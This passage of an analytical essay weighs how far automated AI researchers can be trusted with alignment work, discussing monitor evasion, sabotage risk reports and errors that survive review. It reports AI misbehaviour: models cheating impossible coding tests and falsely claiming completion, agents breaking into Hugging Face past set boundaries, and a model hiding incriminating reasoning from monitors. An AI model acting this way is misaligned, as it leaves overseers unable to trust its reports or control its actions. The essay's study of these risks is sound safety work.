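- AI designs the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the test results.
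- People trust AI to know when it is right, and do not check.

The essay leaves out the option of not checking, which requires more capable AI than most plans start with. It mainly argues that checking only the test results saves people less thought than it seems to. They no longer need to understand the method, but they need a good reason to believe the tests would expose an unsafe model, whatever method the AI came up with. That reason has to cover the AI researcher, its environment and the tests. Anyone who can give such a reason has in effect designed a safety method and left the details to AI, so the arrangement "collapses" into the option where people design the method. It may well be faster, but it needs as much justification as any other human design.

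Checking the AI's reasoning prevents the collapse, but people then have to follow new algorithms, new kinds of experiment and the arguments that connect them. The essay recommends deciding in advance who will do the checking and what standard of evidence they will apply. It also recommends asking whether a weaker model in a more restricted environment could do the job, because that arrangement would be easier to analyse and secure.

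The amount of research makes checking harder. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tried about 150 methods of addressing a single failure. At two hours per method, one person would need seven and a half working weeks to check them all. Checking only the winning method would take an afternoon, but the checker would then be relying on the AI system to have chosen what was worth checking. Bowkis and colleagues point out the same trade-off for safety assessments that use a small selection of AI-written papers.

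OpenAI says that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue", according to Fortune (2026). A person can choose a promising result without examining the reasoning behind it, so the statement doesn't show how much OpenAI's staff check. Several of its teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers because agents now provide much of that help. This removes a chance for one person to notice a problem in another's experiment.

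### A method that improves every test

Suppose an automated researcher proposes a new way to train models to be honest, and the trained model does better on every honesty test. The method may make models more honest, or it may only teach them to pass honesty tests. The researcher may also be misaligned and have proposed something that looks good but will make later models less safe.

| What the company examines | If the method works | If it only teaches models to pass tests | If the proposer is misaligned |
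|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that the proposer worked with | Scores rise | Scores rise | Scores rise |
| Very different tests that the proposer never saw | Scores rise | Scores rise little or not at all | Scores probably rise |
| Honesty in ordinary use, where people can check the facts | Improves | Hardly changes | Probably improves, but perhaps not where it matters most |
| A repeat by people who write their own code | Similar gains everywhere | Similar gains, but only on the familiar tests | Gains may persist, and a fault in the original code may come to light |
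| The proposer's record, reasoning and inner workings | Nothing suspicious | Nothing suspicious, since it may have honestly pursued a poor target | Possible signs of a hidden aim |

Unfamiliar tests and ordinary use can show whether the model has merely learned to pass the original tests, but the original tests themselves cannot. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had automated researchers improve a model's score on only one benchmark. The gains did not carry over to other tests, though methods that had to improve several benchmarks at once did better.

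Ordinary use can also reveal failures that tests miss. Pachocki reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face respected a boundary against manipulating people. They ignored other boundaries, even though this violated the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in different settings.

Better tests do much less to rule out a misaligned proposer. In a hypothetical example, the company starts by assuming a 60% chance that the method works, a 35% chance that it only teaches models to pass tests, and a 5% chance that it comes from a misaligned proposer. The company then runs tests the proposer never saw. A method that works passes them 90% of the time, and one that only teaches models to pass tests passes 30% of the time. A misaligned proposer's method also passes 90% of the time, because the proposer would design it to look good. If the method passes, the chance that it works rises to 78%.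 The chance that the proposer is misaligned also rises, from 5% to 6.5%, because a pass is mostly evidence against the method only teaching models to pass tests.

To bring that figure down, the company has to examine the proposer. Suppose the examination clears an honest proposer 95% of the time and a misaligned one 50% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance that the proposer is misaligned from 6.5% to 3.5%. If the examination instead clears a misaligned proposer 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to 6.2%.

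### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what companies know about a model's intentions comes from the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said such monitoring could be "far more effective" than watching only a model's actions and outputs. A separate OpenAI post on how well models control their reasoning called that reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

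By September 2026 OpenAI's assessment had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Gizmodo quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its written reasoning.

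OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but some of the apparent improvement could come from the decline in monitorability. If the monitors had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved without any change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that the drop was so large, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra.

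Pachocki thinks the ability to test alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise a model's reasoning during training, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki hopes to combine reading that reasoning with directly monitoring activity inside the network, and says the problems are "not necessarily insurmountable". He also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more, but this will happen only if companies wait until they are confident.

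Anthropic has had trouble keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists problems from the company's August 2026 Risk Report, including that this reasoning was extensively exposed to grading.

According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a more efficient network design. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about the possibility that competitors would take the design further and build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

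### Anthropic's attempts at a full argument

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing the kind of argument a company would need before relying on automated researchers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might, of its own accord, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it estimated the risk without claiming that the risk was below some agreed limit. An internal team and METR reviewed the report with access to additional evidence. Both accepted the estimate but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

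Anthropic's (2025) pilot report left out sycophancy and "test-hardcoding", in which a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A company could therefore have accepted the report's whole argument and still had an automated researcher whose methods were fit only for passing tests. The broader February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 also counts it as a threat if a model inadvertently distorts the results of safety research.

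In that report, Anthropic mainly argues that its training is unlikely to give a model consistent dangerous goals, that its tests found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model very probably could not have hidden such goals from those tests. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is too limited in long-term planning and in reasoning out of sight to get past the company's safeguards and do ambitious harm. Anthropic does not think any one of the first three claims would be enough without the others. The report's conclusion about the risk is the same as the pilot's. METR, which saw an unredacted version, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence was "generally clearly represented", though it wanted more analysis in places.

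The argument becomes weaker as models improve. Claims that Opus 4.6 cannot hide or plan certain things will not apply to a model that can do them. Part of the claim about training rests on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar, slightly weaker model that many people had used without serious warning signs. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot use this reasoning for all its future models. If automated research shortened the time between models to a few weeks, the company would have little experience with each model before it had to judge the next.

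Anthropic also says it would consider harmful sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Fully automated alignment research would meet the first of these conditions. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had already raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

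### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest automated researchers could produce a safety assessment that passes extensive human checks and strongly indicates that the next model is safe, but is "catastrophically wrong". This is the sceptics' strongest conclusion, and it does not depend on scheming.

Part of the problem is that if people train AI systems by rewarding research that looks correct to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers are not used to looking for. The paper gives examples of dishonest output from current models, though these are mostly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

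Combining good studies can also lead to a bad conclusion. Imagine ten studies that each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false and makes them all useless, the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 5%. Copies of one model share their training, so they are especially likely to share assumptions, and nobody may know which ones.

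Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on the same process, because releasing a misaligned AI could be the experiment that exposes their error.

Defenders reply with Carlsmith's comparison to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers have to check for many of the same errors, and alignment researchers can use whatever techniques they develop. The sceptics agree that people also make mistakes and share assumptions, so human research is not a perfectly safe alternative.

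The reply is convincing for errors that hurt both fields, such as faulty code or false claims to have finished a task. It is much weaker for errors specific to safety assessments, because customers may never expose exaggerated claims about a model's alignment, as they soon do with claims about its abilities.

Experiments could show how serious this problem is. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also using AI, try to find them. A company could use the results to estimate how often its reviewers miss a serious error, and consider that estimate when deciding how much of a safety case to leave to AI.
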